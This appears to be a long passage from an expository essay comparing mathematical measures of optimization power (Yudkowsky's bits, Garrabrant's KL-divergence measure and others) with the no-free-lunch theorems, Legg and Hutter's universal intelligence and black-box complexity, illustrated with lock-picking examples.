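The proof first uses convex-linearity. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score is the average of the scores for getting each outcome for certain, weighted by probability. For a given p and u, the measure is therefore determined by one number, v(x), for each outcome x. The two invariance conditions imply that changing the unit or zero point of u does not change these numbers.

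By strict monotonicity, averages of v rank all gambles the same way as averages of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0. Leaving the baseline unchanged must score zero, so b equals −a times the baseline's expected utility. Averaging v over q then gives the formula. Conversely, any formula of this form, with a factor a that varies continuously and adjusts to the unit, meets all six conditions.

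The simplest choice is to divide by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar convention in one of its models, where every utility function runs from 0 to 1. In the three-outcome example, the certain middle outcome scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. The order is right, but the score is only expected utility on another scale, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't find it interesting.

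### What the result leaves open

The proposition still allows a clever choice of *a*. A commenter under *mathematical measures of optimization power* suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility across an agent's options. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline gives a measure that meets the six conditions whenever the baseline includes outcomes of different value. In the eight-state example, X7 scores 1.53, X6 scores 1.09, and the even gamble between X7 and X4 scores 0.87.

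This measure also removes the inflation in the printer example. With a utility of minus the number printed, printing 0 scores 1.73 standard deviations on both the ten-digit and the twenty-digit printer. But printing 999 scores almost the same as printing 0, while the bit count puts them about ten bits apart. The measure can also give surprising results when one outcome is enormously valuable. If X7 is worth ten trillion and the other states keep their values, a random pick has an expected utility of over a trillion, so X6 scores −0.38 despite being the second-best of eight states.

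The paper calls sequences of optimization events the most interesting direction for further work, and suggests that scores for independent events should add up, as they do for information. But when total utility is a sum, no measure can satisfy this requirement along with scaling invariance and strict monotonicity, even for two events. Suppose two coin flips pay $1 and $1,000, and utility is the total in dollars. By scaling invariance, guaranteeing a win on either coin earns the same score when we consider that coin alone. If scores add, then guaranteeing a win on the $1 coin and leaving the other to chance must score the same as doing the opposite. But strict monotonicity requires a higher score for guaranteeing the $1,000 win.

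Another possibility, which Yudkowsky suggests in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is to rate a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. The three-outcome example has six plans if we count the three certain outcomes and the three even gambles between two of them. Three of the six have an expected utility of at least 3, so the certain middle outcome scores 1 bit. Four have at least 2, so the gamble between worst and best scores 0.58 bits. The scores now rank plans in the same order as expected utility. However, a gamble's score is not the average of its outcomes' scores, and someone has to decide which plans to list and how to weight them, which is the baseline problem again.

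### Weighted fractions, code lengths and growth rates

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's first attempt kept Yudkowsky's logarithm but weighted each outcome by its utility above the worst one. Their formula takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and converts this share to bits. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome provides 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together provide all of it, so the middle one scores zero, however close its utility is to the best outcome's. The formula therefore fails in the case that motivated it.

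The formula is also sensitive to outcomes that can't happen, which is strange for a measure. Adding a zero-probability outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits and the middle one's from 0 to 0.58. As the added outcome gets worse, the scores approach Yudkowsky's, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible. This contradicts the paper's claim that adding a sufficiently terrible one makes the score arbitrarily small. The formula also breaks the same three conditions as Yudkowsky's.

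John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) treats optimization as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. An efficient code uses short strings for states that are probable under some model, just as Morse code uses one symbol for *e* and four for *q*. If the model makes houses likely, a world with a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than one with a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

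Giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility turns a utility function into such a code. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. Each additional unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Compared with the baseline average, the certain middle outcome takes 0.67 fewer bits and the gamble takes 0.33 more. But doubling the utilities doubles these differences, so the measure is not invariant under scaling. Wentworth acknowledges this freedom in the definition. He is mainly interested in interpretation, since the code length splits into a part for how unpredictable the world is and a part for how far the world is from the model.

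Altair's 2012 proposal gives a score that changes when the same constant is added to every utility. He wanted the sign of optimization power to match the direction in which expected utility was changing, and he wanted constant positive power to produce exponential growth. The rate of change alone would make growth linear, so he divided it by the absolute value of expected utility, though he found the absolute value ad hoc. For two distributions, the equivalent is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. The certain middle outcome scores 0.29 and the gamble scores −0.14. Adding 100 to every utility reduces the 0.29 to less than 0.01.

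Altair defended the special zero point that this requires. He argued that an optimizer with no resources can't do anything, so having none could count as zero utility. He acknowledged that this would add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's concept. One commenter also disagreed with the growth criterion, arguing that utility can grow exponentially only because optimization power itself is growing. The commenter's convention seems better for arguments about AI takeoff, because Bostrom's equation is meant to show when growth would be exponential, and a unit that makes it exponential by definition would settle part of the question in advance.

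### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The most promising proposal in *Optimisation Measures* gives up convex-linearity. It comes from Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, who starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. The optimization in an action is then the least disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. The authors measure disturbance by the KL divergence between the baseline p and a candidate distribution p′:

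D(p‖p′) = sum over outcomes of p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p′(x)]

The score is the smallest value of D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility of q. In the three-outcome example, the distribution that reaches an expected utility of 3 with the smallest divergence gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence is 0.14 bits. Making the middle outcome certain departs from the baseline far more but still scores only 0.14 bits, because the rest of the change is "wasted motion".

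If expected utility falls, the score is negative. Its size is the least disturbance that would bring q back to the baseline's expected utility, which for the even gamble is 0.02 bits. The following table compares the proposals on this example:

| Measure | Certain middle outcome | Even gamble | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
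| Utility-weighted fraction | 0 | 0.40 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Wentworth's code, bits saved | 0.67 | −0.33 | Scaling |
| Altair's proportional gain | 0.29 | −0.14 | Translation |
| Garrabrant's disturbance | 0.14 | −0.02 | Convex-linearity |

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of p and p′ matters. As the authors write the formula, certainty of the best outcome costs infinitely many bits, because p′ gives zero probability to outcomes that are possible under p. The lock with 1,000 settings shows what happens as a thief approaches certainty:

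| Chance of opening the lock | D(p‖p′), as written | D(p′‖p), reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 99.9% | 9.9 bits | 9.9 bits |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 100% | infinite | 10.0 bits |

As written, the formula mostly measures reliability once success is likely, adding about a bit each time the chance of failure halves. A thief who is certain to open a lock scores infinitely many bits, whether the lock has two settings or a billion. The reversed formula gives log₂ 1,000 for certain success, which is Yudkowsky's figure.

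The reversed formula and Yudkowsky's agree when the best outcome is certain, but not in general. For any other certain outcome, restricting the baseline to outcomes at least as good takes exactly the number of bits Yudkowsky's formula gives, but there may be a way to reach the same expected utility with fewer bits. For the middle outcome of three, the reversed formula gives 0.12 bits and Yudkowsky's gives 0.58.

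Theorists of bounded rationality, who study agents with limited capacity to process information, already use the reversed direction. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) subtracts a multiple of this divergence from expected utility as a penalty for changing a policy. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) maximizes expected utility under a limit on the average divergence, and notes that this is equivalent to minimizing the divergence while reaching a required expected utility.

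The solution to this problem multiplies each baseline probability by e^(k·u(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call the same rule a Boltzmann optimizer and k its "optimizing power". In the three-outcome example, an expected utility of 3 requires a k of about 0.27. Doubling the utilities halves k but leaves the divergence at 0.12 bits. Their general definition also allows an optimizer that picks a best outcome for any k above zero, so two optimizers with the same k may optimize by different amounts. Their theorems don't rely on such comparisons, because they concern what happens as k grows without limit.

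Without convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have scores that one can average. For a thief, opening the lock for certain scores infinity and leaving it to chance scores zero, so the average is infinite. Yet a thief who flips a coin to choose between the two scores about 1 bit by Garrabrant's formula as written. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this loss to having entropy without information, and think it matters only to people who want the analogy with Shannon.

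### Desirable results and difficult ones

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* objects to strict monotonicity. Someone who wants to maximize their income could take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. Under strict monotonicity, the job must score higher if it pays more, even if the robbery is much harder to carry out.

The authors replied that measuring difficulty would be reasonable, but one might prefer to credit only useful optimization. A robbery that brings little money and no enjoyment would then not be very impressive. They added that a desirable result can be rough evidence that someone had a wide range of options, whereas a difficult result can't, because people don't usually aim for difficulty. They were willing to drop conditions 4 and 5, but wanted an argument about what the measure was for before choosing replacements.

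The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's bits. If the job ranks above the robbery, the robbery can't score more under any baseline. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead measures how well a utility function predicts an agent's behavior, but that isn't a measure of difficulty either.

A score that doesn't change when utility is rescaled can still depend on the difficulty of the agent's task. In the 2023 discussion, a reader asked how an ideal measure should compare two identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimization power, and that comparisons between different utility functions can be unfair.

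### Orderings without utilities

Altair later stopped using utilities to measure optimization. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he writes that the ranking of states is "emphatically not a utility function". Agents need utilities to choose between uncertain prospects, such as a 70% chance of a good state and a 60% chance of a better one. In his view, natural selection and gradient descent make no such choices, so a theory that covers them needs only an ordering that the system moves up. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure is not defective for failing to meet conditions about expected utility.

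Mateusz Bagiński argued in *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) that the outcomes of most real processes are uncertain, so we need utilities to compare the processes even if they don't use utilities themselves. In his example, one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. We can't determine which agent did better from the ordering of the states alone.

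Averaging Yudkowsky's bits would give each agent a single score. In the eight-state example, the agent that sometimes reaches the best state averages 2.21 bits, and the more consistent agent averages 1.99. With utilities of 0 to 7, the first agent is also slightly ahead, with an average utility of 6 against 5.98. But if X6 is worth 6.9 instead of 6, the consistent agent leads by 6.87 to 6, while the scores in bits don't change. Averaging the bits amounts to using them as utilities, so the baseline determines how much better one state is than the next.

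Altair can avoid this as long as he works with a single deterministic path from one state to another, as he mostly does. But his counterfactual optimization averages gains in bits over many starting states. In the eight-state example, a move from X6 to X7 counts about five times as much in that average as a move from X0 to X1, and nothing in the ordering of the states justifies the difference.

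## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The measures described so far score one outcome or one action. Averaging a search process's results over many problems would also give a single number, and it would reward the breadth that Legg and Hutter require of intelligence. But the no-free-lunch theorems show that if the average gives every possible objective equal weight, all black-box search processes that never repeat a query get the same score.

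### The 1997 theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite search space X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible values. An objective assigns one value to each candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible objectives, where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of values. For 1,000 lock settings and two values, that is 2^1000, or about 10^301.

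In the no-free-lunch theorems, an algorithm is a rule that picks an untried candidate based on the candidates it has already queried and their values. The rule may use random numbers. Evolutionary algorithms and hill climbing fit this definition as long as they avoid repeats. Branch and bound does not fit, because it discards whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions. Neither does gradient descent in its usual form, because it uses the slope of the objective as well as its value.

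Performance can be any function of the sequence of values that the algorithm has seen, such as the best value after 100 queries. It cannot depend on running time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the theorem in a form that amounts to counting objectives. Let s(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that algorithm a sees in its first m queries on objective f. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any m up to |X|, any performance measure c and any score k,

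number of objectives f with c(s(f, m, a)) = k equals number of objectives f with c(s(f, m, b)) = k

The theorems imply more than equal averages. If hill climbing scores 7 on a million objectives, random search and an algorithm that always moves toward worse candidates each also score 7 on a million objectives.

Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm can still beat another more often than it loses, even though their overall results are identical. Suppose one algorithm scores 2, 3 and 1 on three objectives, and the other scores 1, 2 and 3. Both get the same set of scores, but the first wins on two of the three objectives.

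### A proof on three points

An example with three candidates, A, B and C, is enough to show why the theorem holds. Each candidate has a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objectives. The following table shows the values two algorithms get from two queries. The first algorithm always queries A and then B. The second queries A, then C if A's value is 0 or B if it is 1.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed order sees | Adaptive order sees |
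|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each algorithm finds a 1 on six of the eight objectives, a probability of 3/4. They fail on different objectives, but equally often.

No other algorithm can do better or worse. Whichever candidate an algorithm queries first, four of the eight objectives have a 0 there. Two of those four also have a 0 at whichever candidate it queries next. Every algorithm therefore misses twice on exactly two of the eight objectives.

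The same argument works for any finite space. Each new query divides the remaining objectives equally among the |Y| values, so |Y|^(|X|−m) objectives produce any particular sequence of m values. This number doesn't depend on the algorithm, and performance depends only on the sequence, so all deterministic algorithms have the same average performance. An algorithm that uses random numbers is a random choice among deterministic ones, so it has the same average too.

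Giving all objectives equal weight makes the values of different candidates independent, like separate coin flips. The candidates an algorithm has already evaluated then provide no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can use them to improve the search.

### Relabeling the candidates

In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that all non-repeating algorithms perform identically over a set of equally weighted objectives if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling an objective's values among the candidates always produces another objective in the set.

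The 1,000 possible combinations of the silent three-dial lock form such a set, because moving the winning value to another setting gives another possible lock. Every order of trying the settings therefore takes the same average number of queries. Igel and Toussaint give this average as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of winning candidates. For the lock it is 1,001/2, or 500.5.

Now suppose the values at A, B and C never decrease from left to right. Four objectives remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Shuffling 001 can give 100, which isn't in the set, so the set isn't closed under shuffling. An algorithm's first query finds a 1 on three of the four objectives if it starts with C, but on only one if it starts with A.

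Igel and Toussaint also found when the theorem holds for objectives that are not all equally likely. It holds if and only if any two objectives that assign each value to the same number of candidates have the same probability. For example, a thief might think there is a 10% chance that the lock is broken and never opens, and divide the other 90% equally among the 1,000 combinations. All orders of trying the combinations are still equally good.

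Few sets of objectives are closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed when there are three candidates and two possible values, and 31 of 65,535 are closed when there are four candidates. But if a set isn't closed, that guarantees only that at least two algorithms differ on at least one performance measure. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) notes that they may still tie on the measure a user cares about.

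### Active information

In 2009, William Dembski and Robert Marks proposed a way to express the advantage of a well-matched search in bits. If a baseline search succeeds with probability p and the search of interest succeeds with probability q, its *active information* is

log₂(q/p)

A thief who knows the first digit of a three-digit lock and guesses the other two succeeds with probability 1/100 instead of 1/1,000, which is 3.3 bits of active information. A thief who knows the whole combination has about 10 bits. A thief who has the wrong first digit and never tries another cannot succeed, so the active information is negative infinity.

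When success is certain, active information equals the score Yudkowsky's measure gives for reaching the target. The two differ when success depends on luck. A thief who opens the lock with a random guess scores ten bits on Yudkowsky's measure but has zero active information, because the method was no better than chance.

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) uses this measure to show how rare good matches are. It describes a search by its *strategy*, a list of the probabilities of querying each candidate, averaged over the search. For the lock, the correct setting has an average probability of 1/1,000 across all possible strategies, because the strategies as a whole favor no setting. At most a tenth of them can give it a probability of 1/100 or more, since a larger share would raise the average above 1/1,000. In general, at most a fraction 2^−b of strategies gain b bits or more on a fixed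 problem. For the lock, the tenfold improvement is about 3.3 bits, and 2^−3.3 is about a tenth.

This is only an upper limit. If we draw the lists of probabilities uniformly at random, about one strategy in 23,000 achieves the tenfold improvement on the lock.

Montañez proves the same limit for a fixed algorithm facing many problems. He considers all targets of a given size paired with all possible clues, including misleading ones, and finds that at most a fraction 2^−b of these problems give the algorithm b bits. He presents this as an answer to critics who say real problems are not uniformly distributed, because favorable problems are a small fraction of the total whatever the distribution.

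A small fraction of problems can nevertheless make up most of the cases that occur. Suppose that 40% of locks are still on the factory setting of 000 and the rest are spread evenly over the other settings. Trying 000 first helps with only one of the 1,000 combinations, but it succeeds 40% of the time, a gain of 8.6 bits. Montañez accepts this, writing that an expected gain requires a distribution biased toward problems that suit the algorithm.

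He also gives an upper limit on the average chance of success per query:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p)

Here I is the mutual information between the clue and the target, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the target the clue removes. D is the KL divergence of the target's distribution from a uniform one, and the 1 allows for luck. In the factory setting, there is no clue and D is 3.02 bits, so the limit is 40.3%, just above the thief's actual 40% chance. For the thief who knows the first digit, I is 3.3 bits and the limit is 43%, but the actual chance is 1%. Information about the target allows a higher chance of success, but how much it helps on the next query depends on what the information is.

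### The argument for intelligent design

Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He applied the no-free-lunch theorems to evolution in his book *No Free Lunch*. He and Marks later made the argument in terms of active information. Evolution finds working organisms far more often than blind chance would. Search methods that suit their problem this well are rare, so finding one is itself a hard search. Dembski and Marks infer that the information must have come from an intelligent source.

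According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, most scientists who have commented on Dembski's use of the theorems consider it a misuse, and Wolpert called it "written in jello". One problem is that it assumes fitness could equally well have been any function of an organism's genes. Because of physics and chemistry, a gene with one altered letter is likely to work about as well as the original, so the possible fitness functions are not closed under permutation.

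The measure also cannot identify where information comes from. Gravity makes rainwater reliably collect at the lowest point of a valley. If that point occupies a millionth of the valley's area, the rainwater has about 20 bits of active information compared with a random choice of location, all of it due to gravity. A positive score shows only that the process suits the target better than the baseline does, and whoever calculates the score chooses the baseline.

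*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a toy model in which the theorem does apply to natural selection. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed rule that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day the creatures receive a number, and those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. If the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule returns those three unchanged. But if the original population contained all rules in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 has a rule that returns a new number unchanged on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

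In their account, real evolution started from a different population. Molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so rules that a simple circuit can compute were more common from the beginning. Returning the number received is a very simple rule, and creatures that prefer such rules would do much better on day four. The bias that evolution needed could therefore have come from chemistry.

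### Problems with structure

The usual reply to the theorems is that people don't face problems chosen uniformly from all possible ones. Igel and Toussaint make this precise by considering which candidates are neighbors. A set of objectives isn't closed under permutation if neighbors can never differ by the full range of values, or if the objectives have fewer local optima than the maximum possible.

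For example, suppose each query to the clicking lock returns the number of correct digits, from 0 to 3. Turning one dial changes this number by at most 1. Shuffling the values among the settings could put a 3 one dial turn away from a 0, which cannot happen with a clicking lock. The theorems therefore do not rule out the thief with the stethoscope outperforming the one who tries every setting in order.

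Structure helps an algorithm only if the algorithm uses it in the right way. Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's average performance as depending on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems. On clicking locks, a thief who always moves toward fewer correct digits is badly aligned and does worse than random guessing.

The theorem also depends on the search space being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) proves that for objectives on the real numbers, under a mild technical condition, no-free-lunch results hold only in a few extreme cases, such as when the objective is constant. This matters less in practice because a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and so searches a finite space. It matters more that almost all objectives on that finite space look like random noise, unlike the smooth functions that engineers work with.

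Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, illustrates how much a comparison of search algorithms depends on the set of test problems. Sroka ran all 24 fixed orders of querying four candidates on all 16 objectives that assign each candidate one of two values, and the results were consistent with the theorem. When Sroka added and subtracted those objectives to make new test problems, the same query orders showed stable differences in rank.

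Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the same theorem also applies to series of problems. Experience, the usual reason people give for expecting problems to have structure, therefore can't justify that expectation by itself. If every possible continuation of a series is equally likely, then completely solving the past problems gives us no information about the next one. Someone who expects the next problem to resemble the earlier ones is already assuming that some series are more likely than others.

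The reply therefore depends on a premise that data alone can't establish, but the premise is hard to reject because anyone who makes plans relies on it. AISafety.info, an introductory site, uses it to answer the claim that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, noting that a machine would need to do well only in our universe.

### Repeated queries

Many real algorithms don't keep a record of the candidates they have tried. Evolution doesn't, since it tests the same gene variants generation after generation. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct queries, so an algorithm isn't penalized for repeated ones.

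Counting every query, including repeats, changes the result even in the example with three candidates. An algorithm that picks a candidate at random each time repeats its first query on the second with probability 1/3. Averaged over the eight objectives, it finds a 1 within two queries with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 for any algorithm that avoids repeats.

Marshall and Hinton (2009) explain in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that a search that returns to a candidate is equivalent to a search that never repeats itself in a larger space, where the candidate has a duplicate. The duplicate must have the same value as the original, and shuffling values can break this rule, so the set of objectives on the larger space isn't closed under permutation.

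Marshall and Hinton argue that, for any distribution over any set of problems, a simple algorithm that tries the candidates in a random order without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits some of them. They recommend this exhaustive search as a benchmark. They predict that an algorithm that beats it on one set of problems will do worse than it on another set whose relationship to the first is unknown.

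However, nobody picks algorithms at random, and this result doesn't cover an engineer who chooses one for a reason. Marshall and Hinton also assume that testing the same candidate twice gives the same value. In natural selection, organisms with the same genes may die young or have many offspring, depending on luck, so repeated tests provide information that a single test would not.

### Giving simple objectives more weight

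Another reply is to keep averaging over all objectives but change the weights. Everitt and colleagues observe that almost all objectives are random, meaning that no program much shorter than a complete list of their values can generate them. A uniform average is therefore mostly over problems with no pattern. They argue that if some unknown computer program generates the objective, it is more natural to weight programs equally than to weight objectives equally.

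Their weighting depends on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. An objective f has probability

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is its complexity when the program already has a description of the search space and the possible values, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional bit of program length halves the probability.

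This weighting gives a free lunch whenever the search space is large enough. If a lock has a single winning setting and it is the first on the list, a program of some fixed length can describe the objective however long the list is. But there are too few short programs to describe every possible winner, so for at least one setting the program must be about log₂|X| bits or longer. The two objectives assign each value to the same number of candidates but have different probabilities, so Igel and Toussaint's condition fails. Everitt and colleagues also prove that algorithms differ in the average number of queries they need to find the best candidate.

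The free lunch is small. They prove that under this weighting, the average number of queries needed to find the best candidate grows in proportion to the size of the space for every algorithm, even an ideal one that no computer could run. The cause is again the silent lock, a type of problem known as a needle in a haystack. Its objectives are simple, because a program only has to specify where the needle is, but queries give no hint of the location. As the space grows, each position gets less probability, but there are more positions, so the needle objectives together keep at least a fixed share of the total. On these objectives, every search that never repeats a query needs (|X| + 1)/2 queries on average.

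Suppose needles have one millionth of the total weight and the space has 2^60 candidates. Then the average number of queries is at least 576 billion, even if the algorithm solves every other problem on its first attempt. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the constant may be extremely small. The average can also be misleading, since in this example it would describe almost none of the problems the algorithm meets.

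A preference for simplicity is therefore much less useful in search than in prediction. On a needle problem, the prediction that the next setting won't open the lock is almost always right, but it doesn't help anyone find the setting that will.

### Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure

Simplicity weights would still define a single number for every search process, which is what Legg and Hutter tried to provide for intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent by its performance in all computable environments:

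intelligence of agent π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled to a maximum of 1. Black-box search is a special case in which the agent's actions are queries and its reward depends on what it finds. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can determine K for every environment, but the score appears to determine how much credit an agent gets for doing well across many environments.

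But K depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, chess and poker. One agent gets a reward of 1 in chess and 0 in poker, and another gets the reverse. On a machine where chess takes a 3-bit program and poker a 10-bit one, the chess player scores 1/8 and the poker player 1/1,024. A different machine could swap the program lengths and reverse the ranking.

The choice of machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run another's programs. Here a seven-bit interpreter would be enough to reverse the ranking, and real interpreters are much longer.

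Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, an idealized agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores close to the minimum on some others. The measure can rank agents once someone has chosen a reference machine, but it provides no reason to choose one machine over another.

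### The dispute in 2026

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) makes a similar criticism of prediction with these simplicity weights. The complexities per symbol measured by any two fixed reference machines converge as the data sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Anyone comparing particular agents on particular problems is in the second situation.

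Sterkenburg also considers the suggestion that the method is an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and computing limits, so the suggestion doesn't rule out any computable method. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a particular learning method assumes and where those assumptions are appropriate.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, extend the criticism to explanations of why neural networks work well on new data. Statistical theory connects reliable learning with one kind of simplicity, the limited flexibility of a whole class of hypotheses. The simplicity of an individual hypothesis depends on how we encode it, and Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem linking it to success on new data.

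Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But a cubic formula that fits the three observations equally well maps 0 to 9, and it would be the simpler hypothesis in a language where it is a basic operation.

Their solution is to measure program length from an *information vantage point*, which includes everything the observer can already look up. For a reader who owns a copy of *Hamlet*, the title is enough to describe the text. They prove that, from this vantage point, another predictor can do substantially better than simplicity-weighted prediction only if its code contains additional information about the data. They consider this the only known way to justify a bias without relying on past experience.

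This is a good defense of the method for an observer deciding what to predict, because the observer has only one vantage point. It doesn't give a common scale for different search processes. A biochemist can consult databases of protein structures, so a problem that is simple from the biochemist's vantage point may be extremely complex from that of the first living cells. Anyone comparing the biochemist with natural selection would have to decide whose information to use in setting the weights.

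### Choosing the weights

Some comparisons don't depend on how the objectives are weighted. When the values at A, B and C never decrease, an algorithm that starts with C finds a 1 at least as quickly as one that starts with A on each of the four possible objectives, so its average is at least as good under any weighting. Across all possible objectives, if neither algorithm repeats a query, one can't be sometimes better and never worse than the other, because it would then have a higher uniform average, which the theorem rules out.

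Most comparisons are like the one between the two thieves. Suppose each thief has 30 tries per lock, and the combinations are random. The thief with the stethoscope opens every lock that clicks and gives up on silent ones. The thief who tries settings in order has a 3% chance of opening either kind. The stethoscope is the better method if more than 3% of the locks click. Someone who knows both methods perfectly but doesn't know which locks the thieves will meet can't say which thief is the better searcher.

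## Counting queries: black-box complexity

An average over many problems depends on their weights. Theorists who study search algorithms usually avoid weights by counting the queries that the best algorithm needs to solve the hardest problem in a class. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener introduced this number, the *black-box complexity* of the class, in a 2006 paper. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys later results.

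### The best algorithm on the worst problem

For an algorithm A and an objective f, let T(A, f) be the number of queries A makes until it first queries an optimal candidate, counting that last query. The algorithm may use random numbers, so the definition uses the average, E[T(A, f)]. The black-box complexity of a class of objectives F is

minimum over algorithms A of (maximum over objectives f in F of E[T(A, f)])

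For the silent lock, F contains 1,000 objectives, one for each combination. A thief who tries the settings in order from 000 needs 1,000 queries in the worst case, when the combination is 999. A thief who tries them in random order needs 500.5 queries on average, whatever the combination. No algorithm has a lower average on its worst combination, so the complexity of the class is 500.5.

If we add every clicking lock to the class, the silent locks are still in it, so the complexity is still at least 500.5. The measure therefore doesn't show how much a stethoscope helps with the clicking locks. The worst case over a broad class mostly reflects its hardest problems, so theorists tend to study narrow classes whose members share a structure.

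Theorists still use weights to prove that a class of problems is hard. Andrew Yao proved in 1977 that if someone draws the problems at random, with any weights, the average number of queries the best deterministic algorithm needs is a lower bound on the worst case for any randomized algorithm. Theorists therefore look for weights that make this average large, such as equal weights for the silent lock.

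### Bits of outcome and bits of feedback

Suppose any of N candidates could be the only optimum, and each query returns one of k possible answers. A deterministic algorithm always starts with the same query. Its second query depends on the first answer, so there are at most k possible second queries, at most k² possible third queries, and so on. Every candidate must appear somewhere among these, or the algorithm would never find the optimum when it is there. Most of the possible queries come at the last step, so the average search is nearly as long as the longest. This gives a minimum of about

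log N / log k

queries. Rounding this number up and subtracting one gives a bound that holds exactly, and by Yao's result it applies to randomized algorithms too.

Locating the optimum takes log₂ N bits of information, and each answer supplies at most log₂ k bits. With a uniform baseline, reaching the optimum scores log₂ N bits on Yudkowsky's measure. To get this score reliably without advance information about where the optimum is, a search must receive about log₂ N bits of feedback.

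*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* considers a search without feedback, which draws candidates at random until one falls in the target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. An outcome of b bits therefore takes an average of 2^b draws, whereas a search with feedback might need as few as b / log₂ k queries.

The minimum can be far too low because it assumes every answer is equally likely. A silent lock has two possible answers, so the formula gives about ten queries instead of 500.5. But the first answer is almost certain to be no, so it supplies only about a hundredth of a bit of information.

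### OneMax with 100 bits

In OneMax, the standard test problem, the algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits, and each query returns the number of positions in which its string matches the hidden one. With n = 100, there are 2^100 possible targets (about 1.3 × 10^30), so identifying the right one takes 100 bits of information. Each answer is a number from 0 to 100, so it supplies at most log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Dividing 100 by 6.66 gives 15.02, and the exact bound is 15 queries.

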